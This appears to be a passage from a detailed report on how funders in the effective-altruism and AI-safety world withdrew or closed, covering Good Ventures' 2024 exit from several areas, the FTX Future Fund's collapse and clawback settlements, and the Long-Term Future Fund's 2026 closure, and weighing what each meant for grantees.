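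### Notice and final money

The percentages are a poor guide to the effect on grantees, because a small share of Good Ventures' giving can be a large share of a grantee's budget. If a foundation gives $600 million a year, 5 percent is $30 million, enough to pay half the costs of fifteen organizations with budgets of $4 million each. Open Philanthropy gave Wild Animal Initiative, which supports research on the lives of wild animals, roughly $2 million a year, half its budget. The Shrimp Welfare Project, which helps shrimp farms stun the animals before slaughter, depended on Open Philanthropy for 80 to 90 percent of its funding.

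The table counts the warning from the announcement, since the dates of the private messages are not public.

| Grantee | Old funding lasted until | Warning | Known final grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild Animal Initiative | June 2026 | Two years | None |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | End of 2025 | About 18 months | None |
| New York University's Wild Animal Welfare Program | August 2025 | About 14 months | $200,000 |
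| Lightcone (LessWrong and new projects) | About October 2025, if spent evenly | About 16 months | None |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Not public | Not public | $423,500 |
| Rethink Priorities | Not public | Not public | None |

Wild Animal Initiative got the two years' warning that seems reasonable when one funder supplies most of a charity's income, and the shrimp charity got only six months less. But the length of the warning depended mostly on the luck of when a grant ended. Wild Animal Initiative was one year into a three-year, $6 million grant, which Open Philanthropy confirmed it would pay in full. A similar charity whose grant ended in July 2024 would have had almost no warning, unless it received an extra grant.

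The New York University programme may have been such a case. Good Ventures' *New York University* page records an exit grant of $200,000 in July 2024, following support in August 2022. The Navigation Fund later gave the programme about $200,000 a year, so the exit grant probably covered the year to August 2025. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, received its exit grant in the same month, worth about three quarters of the $552,500 in earlier support recorded on Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation AI safety policy advocacy* page. Good Ventures did not publicly connect either grant with the withdrawal, but their timing and subjects are consistent with it.

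Wild Animal Initiative's response shows why early notice is useful even without extra money. It judged it reckless to spend at the old rate until 2026 and then lose half its income, so it began cutting costs well before the last payment. It planned to give outside researchers $670,000 in 2025 instead of $2 million, citing Open Philanthropy's exit. It kept most of its own staff, so much of the loss fell on university scientists who had no grant from Good Ventures and would not have been notified. The charity's income from other donors had already fallen from $1.7 million in 2022 to $1.3 million in 2023.

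### Moskovitz's explanation

Moskovitz explained the decision more fully than Good Ventures had. He objected when people reduced it to a fear of bad publicity, although he had at first seemed to accept a comment to that effect. He listed energy, attention, stress and political influence as resources more limited than money. He wrote that Good Ventures had kept expanding as though all of them were infinite, and that each new subject had brought more of the same strain.

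Insect welfare was one of his examples. He had thought about it for a long time and was still not convinced that insects deserved money more than chickens, cows or pigs did. The sums were small, but the number of such causes kept growing, and he preferred to let someone who felt strongly about them take over. He thought moral concern for digital minds was legitimate, but worried that work on the subject would lead people to think AI is dangerous only if it becomes conscious.

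He also felt responsible for what grantees did with the money, and did not want to discover again that he had funded a platform for someone he loathed. He had tried judging grants one by one, but found that his impressions when approving a grant did not predict what would later trouble him. By then he did not fully trust Open Philanthropy's judgment either. He preferred to stop funding some valuable work rather than continue that way.

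A participant suggested that Good Ventures could avoid this by giving a large endowment to an independent grantmaker, and then truthfully say that it did not choose the grants. Moskovitz had once proposed the same thing, but his team had told him it was naive to expect critics to accept that answer. In 2019, Good Ventures had made a grant for unrelated work to a group that later backed the district attorney Chesa Boudin, and because of this many people in San Francisco blamed Moskovitz for supporting Boudin, although he had not voted for him.

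Habryka agreed that an endowment would not protect Moskovitz's reputation, but thought it would still give the field a second decision-maker, which both of them wanted. Moskovitz's objection is strong against an endowment, which pays for unknown people to do unknown things indefinitely. It is weaker against an ordinary tie-off grant, which supports a known organization for a year or two and can be openly described by the funder as its last.

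Moskovitz chose to withhold details and be "less legible" because, in his experience, people in the movement used any further information to dispute where he had drawn the line. The discussion partly supports his view. He answered questions for hours, felt that people kept misreading him, and eventually decided that speaking up had been a mistake. But others thanked him and found his comments more useful than the official announcement.

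### Whether grantees could repeat the reason

The official explanation worked well for some grantees. Wild Animal Initiative told its supporters that several sources had assured it that Open Philanthropy still thought its work was effective, and that the change came from the board's wish to focus on fewer subjects. Another funder could believe this, because a donor can have too little attention to keep funding a charity without finding anything wrong with it.

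The explanation was less convincing elsewhere. One participant asked why digital minds should take so much more attention than technical AI safety research, and suspected that "limited capacity" was a polite way of saying that the donors did not believe in the work. Pollock called the announcement generic and almost without substance. Lightcone had a worse problem, because any funder that looked into its case would learn that a major donor considered association with its community damaging, and might worry about its own reputation. A letter from Good Ventures specifying which concerns did and did not apply to Lightcone might have helped, though it could also have confirmed the worry.

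Critics also objected to the surprise. One compared the exit to a mass layoff, for which American employers must give more notice than for a single dismissal. The comparison is apt because a mass layoff leaves many people in one place suddenly looking for the same few jobs, and the exit left many grantees in one small field suddenly looking for the same few donors. The critic did not think a funder was bound by its past grants, but thought it owed the grantees patience because its earlier choices had helped put them in this position. The grants with known end dates gave far more time than the 60 days that American law requires for mass layoffs, but the critic could not have known this in June 2024 and had asked for the timetable.

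Another participant raised a problem that began long before the exit. Most of these nonprofits received roughly what their work cost, so they had no money for finding new donors. The participant estimated that sales and marketing often make up 20 to 60 percent of a growing business's costs, and suggested that 20 to 40 percent of Open Philanthropy's money might reasonably go towards attracting other funding. That seems very high for a research group, but the basic complaint is fair, because a funder that wants its grantees to depend on it less should pay for the staff time they need to find other donors.

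Some participants defended the decision. One thought it healthier for a subject to be paid for by people who wholeheartedly believe in it. He or she expected the best projects to find such donors, but worried that some great ones would be hurt. Good Ventures was also under no obligation to fund subjects its founders doubted, and the better criticisms were about how it left.

### The Navigation Fund steps in

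The animal charities quickly found a successor funder. By the end of 2024, The Navigation Fund had made a non-binding commitment to sustain funding through 2026 for every recurring grantee that Open Philanthropy's farm animal welfare programme could no longer support. Wild Animal Initiative expected about $1 million, enough to replace Open Philanthropy's share for the second half of 2026. New York University's programme gained about a year and a half of funding, and the Shrimp Welfare Project about a year.

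The shrimp charity especially needed a donor willing to pay for its overheads. The electrical stunners it gives to farms are easy to explain and have an obvious effect, so its other supporters could pay for those. But the charity can't install them without paid staff, and Open Philanthropy had largely been paying the staff.

Habryka had argued in June that the unusual subjects now losing support were what had attracted donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Jed McCaleb to the movement. Moskovitz found this hard to believe and thought that his own dominance was keeping other donors away. The arrival of the Navigation Fund, McCaleb's foundation, is consistent with both arguments. McCaleb's money did go to unusual subjects, but wild animal welfare had not been a priority for the fund until Good Ventures left.

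After the rescue, the charities still depended on large donors. The fund had started only in 2023, and it would decide in late 2026 whether to support Wild Animal Initiative for another year. The charity thought a renewal through 2027 was more likely than not, but doubted that support would last through 2028. It aimed to be able to operate without either funder by the end of 2027, and was trying to raise $240,000 in 2024 from people giving $10,000 or less. The commitment also covered only recurring animal welfare grantees, which excluded digital minds work and Lightcone. Scientists who had received separate grants for work on insect sentience had to look elsewhere for funding. The new Arthropoda Foundation was formed to help them, but by late 2024 it had not replaced all of the lost money.

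### Open Philanthropy's search for donors

Open Philanthropy had always planned to work with more donors once it was spending as much as Good Ventures wanted. Berger wrote that the withdrawal had brought that plan forward. He advertised for someone to lead a partnerships team and invited philanthropists to get in touch if they wanted advice on giving at least $1 million a year in new areas. He also asked to hear from anyone interested in funding work on digital minds, but did not mention invertebrates or wild animals.

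Habryka doubted that a new donor could be independent of Moskovitz while relying on the same staff, who would still have Good Ventures' reputation in mind. He thought that if Open Philanthropy found another donor giving more than about $200 million, some of the staff should leave and set up a separate organization. Moskovitz said he would be happy to leave Open Philanthropy's board, or to enlarge it so that his vote counted for less, but he thought his power came from the lack of other donors rather than from his seat.

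The search has had some success. Open Philanthropy has been able to refer AI governance applications to more than 20 other philanthropists, though each gave far less than it did and most were interested in only a narrow range of projects. In 2026 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, hired Joe Huston to lead its work with other donors. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list of the field's main funders, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants at $400 million in 2025, nearly three quarters of the listed total. Its grants are expected to reach $1 billion in 2026, but its share would fall to a little over half because other funders also expect to give much more.

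Those are forecasts, and much of the expected change comes from two funders. Longview Philanthropy would have to increase its grants from $60 million to $350 million, and the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025, would have to give $250 million. More donors also help only if some of them want to pay for what the biggest one refuses. If the biggest donor excludes a group because of its ties to the rationality community, other cautious donors may exclude it too.

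### Lightcone's appeals to the public

Open Philanthropy had already ended its support for most of Lightcone's other work with the 2023 exit grant, and the new policy made LessWrong ineligible too. Habryka knew this by June 2024, when he mentioned an email about it in the discussion that month. The last grants were meant to cover two years from October 2023. In a later appeal quoted by Pollock, he wrote that most Open Philanthropy staff working on AI safety still thought LessWrong very much worth funding. This is a grantee's account of its funder's views, but it is consistent with Good Ventures' statement that the staff had not made the decision.

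By then Lightcone had lost two of its three biggest funders. The one that remained was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Tallinn's money. At the end of 2024, Lightcone Infrastructure asked the public for about $3 million, which turned out to be slightly less than it needed. In 2025 it spent $3.1 million, net of income from its event venue, and donations covered that almost exactly. The spending included a $1 million interest payment on the venue, deferred from 2024.

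Lightcone Infrastructure needed about $2 million for 2026 and hoped for $3 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to add 12.5 percent to donations, up to $325,000. Lightcone warned that if it raised less than $1.4 million, it expected to shut down and start selling the venue. By June 2026, its *Our 2026 Fundraiser* page showed $1,457,155 towards a $2 million goal, just above the $1.4 million threshold, though that figure may omit gifts made in other ways.

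Lightcone has therefore survived, and *AI safety funder bulletin* lists it among the field's grantmakers through its new programme, Lightcone Commons. But it has had to ask the public for money each winter, with its existence in doubt. It also runs a website that its likely donors read every day, an unusual advantage that a policy institute of the same size would not have had if it lost the same grant.

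### Rethink Priorities

Rethink Priorities, a research organization that compares ways of doing good, stood to lose funding from the withdrawal in more than one field. In January 2024, five months before the announcement, Open Philanthropy had recommended $2.1 million for its work on animal welfare, global health, surveys, AI policy and several other subjects, according to Good Ventures' *Rethink Priorities* page. The page does not include a breakdown by subject or the length of the grant, so it is impossible to tell how much of the abandoned work the money covered.

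A few months after the announcement, the forum post *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* (2024) asked organizations to report what they had lost. A representative of Rethink Priorities replied that Good Ventures' support for farmed invertebrates and wild animals had paid for much of Rethink Priorities' work over the previous 18 months. The Navigation Fund had agreed to sustain the organization's insect research through 2026, but its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding.

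The representative also believed the change had cost Rethink Priorities significant money for research on digital sentience, but called this estimate speculative. Open Philanthropy had only been considering digital minds as a new focus area, so some of the loss may have been grants that Rethink Priorities expected but never had. The organization had raised some replacement funds but had no long-term commitments. Researchers on one-year contracts have reason to look for more secure jobs, so a field can lose them while it still has funding.

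That forum post is the closest thing to a public follow-up on the 2024 exit, and neither funder organized it. Only a handful of organizations described their losses. Leaf, which runs programmes for teenagers, replied that it was short of money partly because Open Philanthropy had stopped funding groups for high-school students, but it is unclear whether that policy was part of the same decision. Organizations that had closed, or that hoped to regain Good Ventures' funding, were unlikely to answer. Open Philanthropy knew who had received its messages and could have followed up with all of them a year later.

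### The October 2025 update

On 1 October 2025, a little over fifteen months after the announcement, Open Philanthropy reported that Good Ventures was again open to supporting work on digital minds. Good Ventures would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a couple of smaller areas such as macrostrategy (research on the big questions that shape humanity's long-term future). It would judge these case by case for the time being. Open Philanthropy did not think the change was huge in practice, because by then it could take more proposals to other donors.

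The update helps clarify an earlier dispute. In 2024 Habryka claimed that Open Philanthropy would not fund anyone even close to right of centre in American politics. Another participant replied, without elaborating, that this was false, and others pointed to older grants to the Niskanen Center and to a criminal justice project at the American Conservative Union. If Good Ventures could consider a "wider range" of such work in 2025, it must have restricted its funding before then, as Habryka said, though perhaps without a total ban. Right-of-centre groups would have benefited from knowing the limits at the time.

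Open Philanthropy did not mention invertebrates, wild animals or the rationality community. A few weeks later, Lightcone wrote in its appeal that most large funders still could not support it because of political or institutional constraints.

The update most helped groups that had kept their researchers with other donors' help, though they had needed it least. Groups that had let their researchers go could now apply, but would have to recruit before they could do the work. The Foundation for American Innovation could in principle apply again too, but if its exit grant lasted a year, the money had run out a few months before the update.

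An extra year of exit funding kept the malaria medicine programme in Chad running, so GiveWell still had a programme to return to when it changed its mind. Good Ventures could have protected work on digital minds in the same way fairly cheaply. Keeping together a team of three researchers, each costing $140,000 a year, would have taken $525,000 for fifteen months. Good Ventures did not know in June 2024 that it would come back, and it cannot pay to preserve everything it leaves. But it had described the problem as a lack of attention, which may pass, rather than a fault in the work. A funder that leaves for such a reason should expect a higher chance of returning than one that leaves because the work has failed.

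Reopening an area case by case also brings back some of the uncertainty that a clear exit removes. A grantee told it may be eligible can't budget for the money, but it may hesitate to redesign its work for another funder. Other donors may wait to see whether Good Ventures funds the work. The Navigation Fund, for instance, would have reason to wonder whether its support for animal charities was meant to be permanent or only to last until Good Ventures reconsidered.

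Open Philanthropy could have limited the confusion by publishing what it would now consider funding and the date of the next review. Instead, it promised to share clearer limits once it had them. It had not yet decided which team would handle digital minds or whether to invite applications, so at first a former grantee could do little except write to its old programme officer.

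## Funders that closed: the FTX Future Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund

Good Ventures stopped funding some areas but kept operating, so it could pay the grants it had promised and later reverse its decisions. The FTX Future Fund collapsed within days in November 2022, leaving promised grants unpaid and past grantees exposed to legal demands. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers chose to close it in August 2026, while it still had about $3.7 million to give away.

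### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund's money came mainly from Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund opened in February 2022 and hoped to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other work on the long-term future. The Center for AI Safety received $6.5 million between May and September. The fund also gave people outside it budgets for recommending grants. Many grant recipients were individuals or very new groups with no reserves and no lawyer.

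The fund's staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In a public statement, they wrote that they could no longer process grants, that they had fundamental questions about the integrity of the businesses that financed the fund, and that many committed grants would probably go unpaid. They apologized, gave grantees an email address and offered to answer questions in a personal capacity.

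The statement was about as good as it could be when the funder had no money to offer. It came at once, gave the true reason and held out no false hope. Grantees could not learn from it whether a particular promised payment would arrive, but anyone who read it carefully would have planned to receive nothing. Grantees could also cite the exchange's bankruptcy to other foundations, which could not mistake it for a judgment on the grantees' research.

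### Why a bankrupt donor's estate can demand money back

Some grantees who had been paid in full were worse off than they first thought. When a company goes bankrupt, its remaining assets form an estate, whose managers recover what they can for the company's creditors. FTX's creditors were mostly customers who had lost access to their deposits. American law lets an estate demand the return of certain payments the company made before it failed, which is called a clawback. Without this rule, the owners of a failing business could give its assets to their friends just before filing for bankruptcy.

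Whether the estate can seek to recover a grant depends first on when it was paid. The federal Bankruptcy Code covers payments made up to two years before the filing, and state laws, which the estate can also use, often cover about four. The Future Fund had existed for less than nine months, so all its grants fell within the period.

Next, the estate has to show that the payment was improper. It can do this by proving either that the company meant to cheat its creditors, or that the company was insolvent at the time and got less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return. A donor gets nothing of financial value for a grant, so a dispute with a charity is mostly about whether the company was already insolvent.

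A recipient who took the money in good faith may keep it to the extent that they gave value for it. This defense protects a landlord who provided an office in return for rent, but it hardly helps a charity. Federal law also shields some charitable gifts from individuals, but not gifts from companies. The estate does not have to prove that the grantee knew of any fraud, and having already spent the money is not a defense.

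The estate generally had two years from the bankruptcy filing to sue, unless both sides agreed to extend the deadline. A cautious grantee that still held Future Fund money would therefore have waited until late 2024 to spend it.

### How the settlements worked

Most such disputes end in a settlement, because a trial is expensive for both sides. Suppose the estate demands $1 million and has a 60 percent chance of winning, and a trial would cost each side $200,000. The estate would gain $400,000 on average from going to court, and the grantee would lose $800,000. Any settlement between those two figures is better for both sides than a trial. The estate may also accept less from a grantee that has little money left, since it couldn't collect the full amount anyway.

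The terms varied considerably. Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that then housed EA Funds, agreed to pay about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Lightcone Infrastructure returned around half of its Future Fund money and spent another 15 percent of the original amount on legal fees, according to an appeal that Pollock quotes. That left it with about 35 percent. Its head, Oliver Habryka, also wrote that he had spent most of a year's energy on the legal defence.

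These proportions can leave a grantee worse off than if it had never received the grant. Suppose a charity got $1 million in April 2022 and had spent $600,000 by November. If it settles for half the grant and pays its lawyers another 15 percent, the dispute costs $650,000. Only $400,000 of the grant remains, so the charity has to take $250,000 from other donors, who gave it for research and not to compensate an exchange's customers. The charity did get $600,000 of work done, but it would not have hired for that work if it had known how little of the grant it could keep.

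Not every grantee tried to keep as much as possible. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, announced soon after the collapse that it would return its $1.25 million grant, because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. That is a strong argument, because a funder can't owe its grantees other people's deposits. It became a little weaker in October 2024, when a court approved a plan to repay most customers more than the dollar value of their accounts on the day of the bankruptcy. But many customers had owned cryptocurrencies whose prices had since risen, so they had still lost a lot, and nobody settling in 2023 could have counted on such a plan.

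### Emergency money

Other funders reacted quickly, though they had also lost a partner and had to protect their own budgets.

- Open Philanthropy invited applications from Future Fund grantees whose work fell within its own long-term focus areas. One of its lawyers, Molly Kovite, published a plain explanation of the legal risks within days.
- Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund pointed applicants to its fast "speculation grants". About twenty volunteers, with a combined budget of around $4 million, could recommend these at any time of year.
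- Nonlinear, a small organization that supports AI safety projects, offered bridge grants of less than $10,000, with an application form that took under ten minutes.

Small bridge grants could support an individual who had left a job for a promised stipend, but they were too small to help an organization that had signed a lease and hired ten people. Larger groups had to go to Open Philanthropy, which was then pausing most new commitments to work on the long-term future while it considered what the collapse meant for its own standards. Its caution made sense because many more applicants were now competing for its money, but the pause could also delay applications from groups that had never taken FTX money.

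Private donors replaced part of the lost funding for grantees who knew them. In the appeal Pollock quotes, Lightcone thanked Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Jed McCaleb for $1 million each in 2023, and two others for a combined $150,000. Lightcone's annual spending still fell from $8 million to $3 million, and the named gifts would have covered less than half of that difference for a single year. Few grantees had such contacts, and both of the largest donors had made their fortunes in cryptocurrency, so a deeper crash might have ended their giving as well.

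### Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed

The Long-Term Future Fund specialized in grants too small or speculative for most foundations. According to EA Funds, which ran it, the fund made more than 820 grants in nine years, worth just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each on average. In 2023 it raised enough from the public to receive all the matching money Open Philanthropy had offered, and it did not cite a lack of money as its reason for closing.

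Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, explained the decision to close it in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). The post appeared on 11 August 2026, the same day a replacement launched (EA Forum, *Transformative AI Fund*, 2026). Parikh stressed that the other managers might not share all of his reasons.

One reason was that several organizations now make many small grants for AI safety research, training and policy, whereas the fund had few competitors in 2017. Another was that the managers had other work that seemed more valuable to them. The fund had always relied on part-time grantmakers who spent most of their time running organizations or doing research. Parikh thought full-time grantmakers lose touch with the work they fund and find it hard to back promising ideas that others look down on.

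The remaining reason was friction with the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism. The grants that excited Parikh most were often legally awkward, such as those to individuals, to companies or for work close to politics. They took up a lot of the centre's time and exposed it to risk, and Parikh had begun to consider only grants it could easily handle. He called this a reasonable tradeoff for the centre but not one he wanted to make himself. Before the two organizations merged, EA Funds had told donors that it would keep raising money for the Long-Term Future Fund and making grants from it. It expected little outward change "at least in the near-term", and this more limited promise proved accurate.

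None of these reasons reflects badly on the grantees, and any grantee could repeat the explanation to another funder. But the explanation came after people had begun to guess. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders*, which was online by June 2026, described the fund as "dying" and asked a very wealthy reader to rescue it. It also invited the staff to say if they had money and were holding it back for other reasons. A donor who answered the plea in June would have given to a fund that was about to close. The balance in August suggests that the fund's shortage of willing managers mattered more than any shortage of cash.

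### A new fund with a new name

EA Funds started the Transformative AI Fund rather than keep the Long-Term Future Fund's name and appoint new managers. Parikh's argument for this was that the old fund's record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people, and that a new team should not inherit a reputation it had not earned. Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs the new fund full time, with Parikh as an adviser.

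The new fund accepts applications at any time from people with no connections, the feature Parikh most wanted to preserve. EA Funds expects most grants to be below $150,000 and very few to exceed $300,000. The new fund's scope is narrower than that of the old one, which could support work on any threat to the long-term future. It will pay for biosecurity and nuclear projects only where they involve AI, so a biologist who had a grant from the old fund for pandemic work unrelated to AI cannot get support from the new one.

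Starting afresh was honest towards donors, but it meant that Giving What We Can's evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund no longer applied. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate and directs some of their money, had recommended the fund after evaluating it. Its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) explains that it can't apply that evaluation to a fund with a different team. EA Funds has agreed to a new evaluation, but it will not take place until early 2027.

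The timing was also unlucky, because Longview Philanthropy was closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, the only other fund Giving What We Can had been sending this money to. Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements and found only one ready for evaluation, a fund for nuclear weapons policy. Some donations that arrive from October 2026 may therefore sit unspent until 2027. Neither closure alone caused this delay, but each fund could have asked the donors' advisers earlier whether other funds were about to close.

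### The last $3.7 million

The managers thought donors had trusted them personally, so they kept control of most of the balance. About $2.8 million, or three quarters of the balance, is for existing applicants and similar projects. The other $0.9 million went to the Transformative AI Fund, which otherwise could not have made grants until it raised money. This would pay for about twenty grants at the old fund's average grant size.

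Most of the managers' share was to go through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Habryka, one of the fund's managers, had just launched. Its provisional list of funders showed the Long-Term Future Fund contributing about $2 million, which would leave the fund roughly $0.8 million to grant to existing applicants in the usual way.

Lightcone Commons lets several funders consider the same applications. Each funder ranks the projects it would fund or names evaluators whose rankings it trusts. If two funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. A funder with $10 million and one with $5 million who both want to give a project $90,000 would pay $60,000 and $30,000. No funder can block another's grant. The platform charges 3 percent and pays the evaluators another 2 percent.

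Habryka expected the first round to distribute between $15 million and $25 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz of Good Ventures planned to give about $5 million, with $10 million over the first year if the round went well. Without Moskovitz, the other pledges came to a little over $9 million at their stated minimums, so his participation may have decided whether Tallinn's condition was met. Two years earlier, Good Ventures had ruled out further grants to Lightcone. Moskovitz still controls where his money goes, but a project he dislikes can now reach other donors through the same application. By mid-November 2026, Lightcone Commons had decided the grants and published a report on the round.

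The managers had an obvious conflict of interest, since Habryka's organization stood to gain from the transfer. Lightcone waived its fees on the fund's contribution, worth about $100,000 on $2 million. The waiver did not cover fees on money from other donors, who may be more likely to use the platform because a well-known fund has joined. A commenter under Parikh's post pointed out that fees are a smaller problem than personal ties, because in such a small field the people choosing the grants are often friends or former colleagues of the applicants. The managers could address much of this by publishing every grant made from the last $2.8 million and any ties to the recipient. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, each funder on the platform decides whether to make its grants public.

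### What applicants and past grantees heard

The fund treated waiting applicants well. If they had agreed to let it share their applications with other funders, it sent the applications to Lightcone Commons and told them by email. They did not have to apply again and could edit the imported version. Parikh promised that everyone with a live application would get an answer either way, and that the fund would tell anyone whose application it passed to Lundin's team. The platform aimed to announce its recommendations by 23 October, ten weeks after the closure, and funders then had two months to pay.

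This was a clear improvement on 2023. In comments under its April 2023 grant report, the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) said it had put on hold about 40 percent of the grants that met its standard because it was unsure of its future income. One applicant wrote that they had heard nothing since the end of April, and another reader knew an applicant who had no idea that grants were being put on hold. Like grantees whose funder keeps saying "maybe", these applicants were left waiting, but they had not been told that their grants were still possible.

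Past grantees who hoped for renewal got much less attention in 2026. Parikh's announcement addressed donors and applicants but gave no advice for grantees whose funding would run out that autumn. They could apply to the Transformative AI Fund, but EA Funds had warned that answers would be slow in the first few months. They could also apply to Lightcone Commons, but had only twelve days to make the first round. Anyone who missed that deadline would wait until about 23 January 2027 for an answer.

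Spending the $2.8 million on final grants to the past year's grantees, instead of considering new applications, would have been a poor use of the money. At the fund's average of around ninety grants a year, each grantee would have received about $31,000, but many of the grants were for single projects that were supposed to end, and the people waiting for an answer would have received nothing. A better compromise was to write to everyone whose grant was due to end within six months, tell them about the deadline and set aside a few hundred thousand dollars for those who would otherwise have to stop in the middle of their work.

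### The two closures compared

| | FTX Future Fund | Long-Term Future Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | Closure announced in August 2026, with final grants planned for late 2026 |
| Reason | Bankruptcy of the donor's companies | Managers moving to other work, friction with the host charity, more funders in the field |
| Final money | None, and some grantees had to repay | About $2.8 million for applicants and other projects, but no tie-off grants announced for past grantees |
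| Help towards other funders | Informal help from former staff, emergency grants from others | Applications shared with permission, a seed grant for a new fund |
| Follow-up | None by the fund, which had no staff left | None announced |

The Long-Term Future Fund had no excuse for omitting the follow-up. Parikh and Habryka both still work in grantmaking, and a short survey of the last hundred or so grantees a year later would cost little. It would show whether the many new funders that Parikh cited as a reason for closing pay for the small, odd projects that the fund supported.

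### Preparing for another forced exit

A funder that has lost its money can't give notice, pay a tie-off grant, reduce its support in stages or match donations. Its staff can still tell the truth quickly and help people personally, as the Future Fund's staff did. Any other help has to be arranged before the money is lost.

Paying each grant in full at the start protects grantees from unpaid promises if the donor simply runs out of money. If the donor is insolvent, however, early payment makes the clawback larger, because the estate can demand only what the grantee has received. A foundation can avoid the problem by promising only money that the donor has already given it, ideally years earlier, and that it keeps separate from the donor's business. The Future Fund instead made large commitments that depended on the continued success of one young company.

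Grantees could hardly have discovered the fraud, which professional investors with far more access had missed. They could have limited the damage by treating a new donor's money as less certain than an old foundation's, for instance by using it for fixed-term posts and keeping a reserve of several months' expenses from other sources. A new group with only one donor can't do this. Grantees facing the same estate and legal questions can also share a lawyer, which would have saved some of the money that Lightcone and others spent on separate lawyers.

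Other funders can also prepare for a sudden collapse, and Lightcone Commons already has two rules that would help. Under the first, a funder that commits to grants and then fails to pay within two months is barred from future rounds, and the platform promises to look for a replacement. Under the second, approved individuals can make grants immediately from their own budgets. If one of them gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the project wins in the next round refills that person's budget. An emergency fund run this way could pay people within days, and it could reuse the money as long as most of the projects later won support.

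The next funder forced to close may be brought down by a fall in the value or revenue of AI companies rather than by fraud. In notes written for a strategy meeting in October 2026, Chen asked how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter passed on an AI model's estimate of 10 percent but would have guessed higher. Another wondered whether money would matter less in that case, since dangerous AI might be further away. That may be true for the cause as a whole, but research groups would still have to pay their staff.

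A fall in share prices would mainly threaten future grants. Past grants would normally be safe from clawback, because the donors would be poorer but still solvent. Funders can protect against the loss of future grants by holding a reserve. A foundation that gives $50 million a year and holds $100 million in cash or safe bonds can give every grantee up to two years' notice, whatever happens to the rest of its wealth. But if AI shares doubled, keeping that reserve out of them would cost the foundation a $100 million gain, equal to two years of grants.
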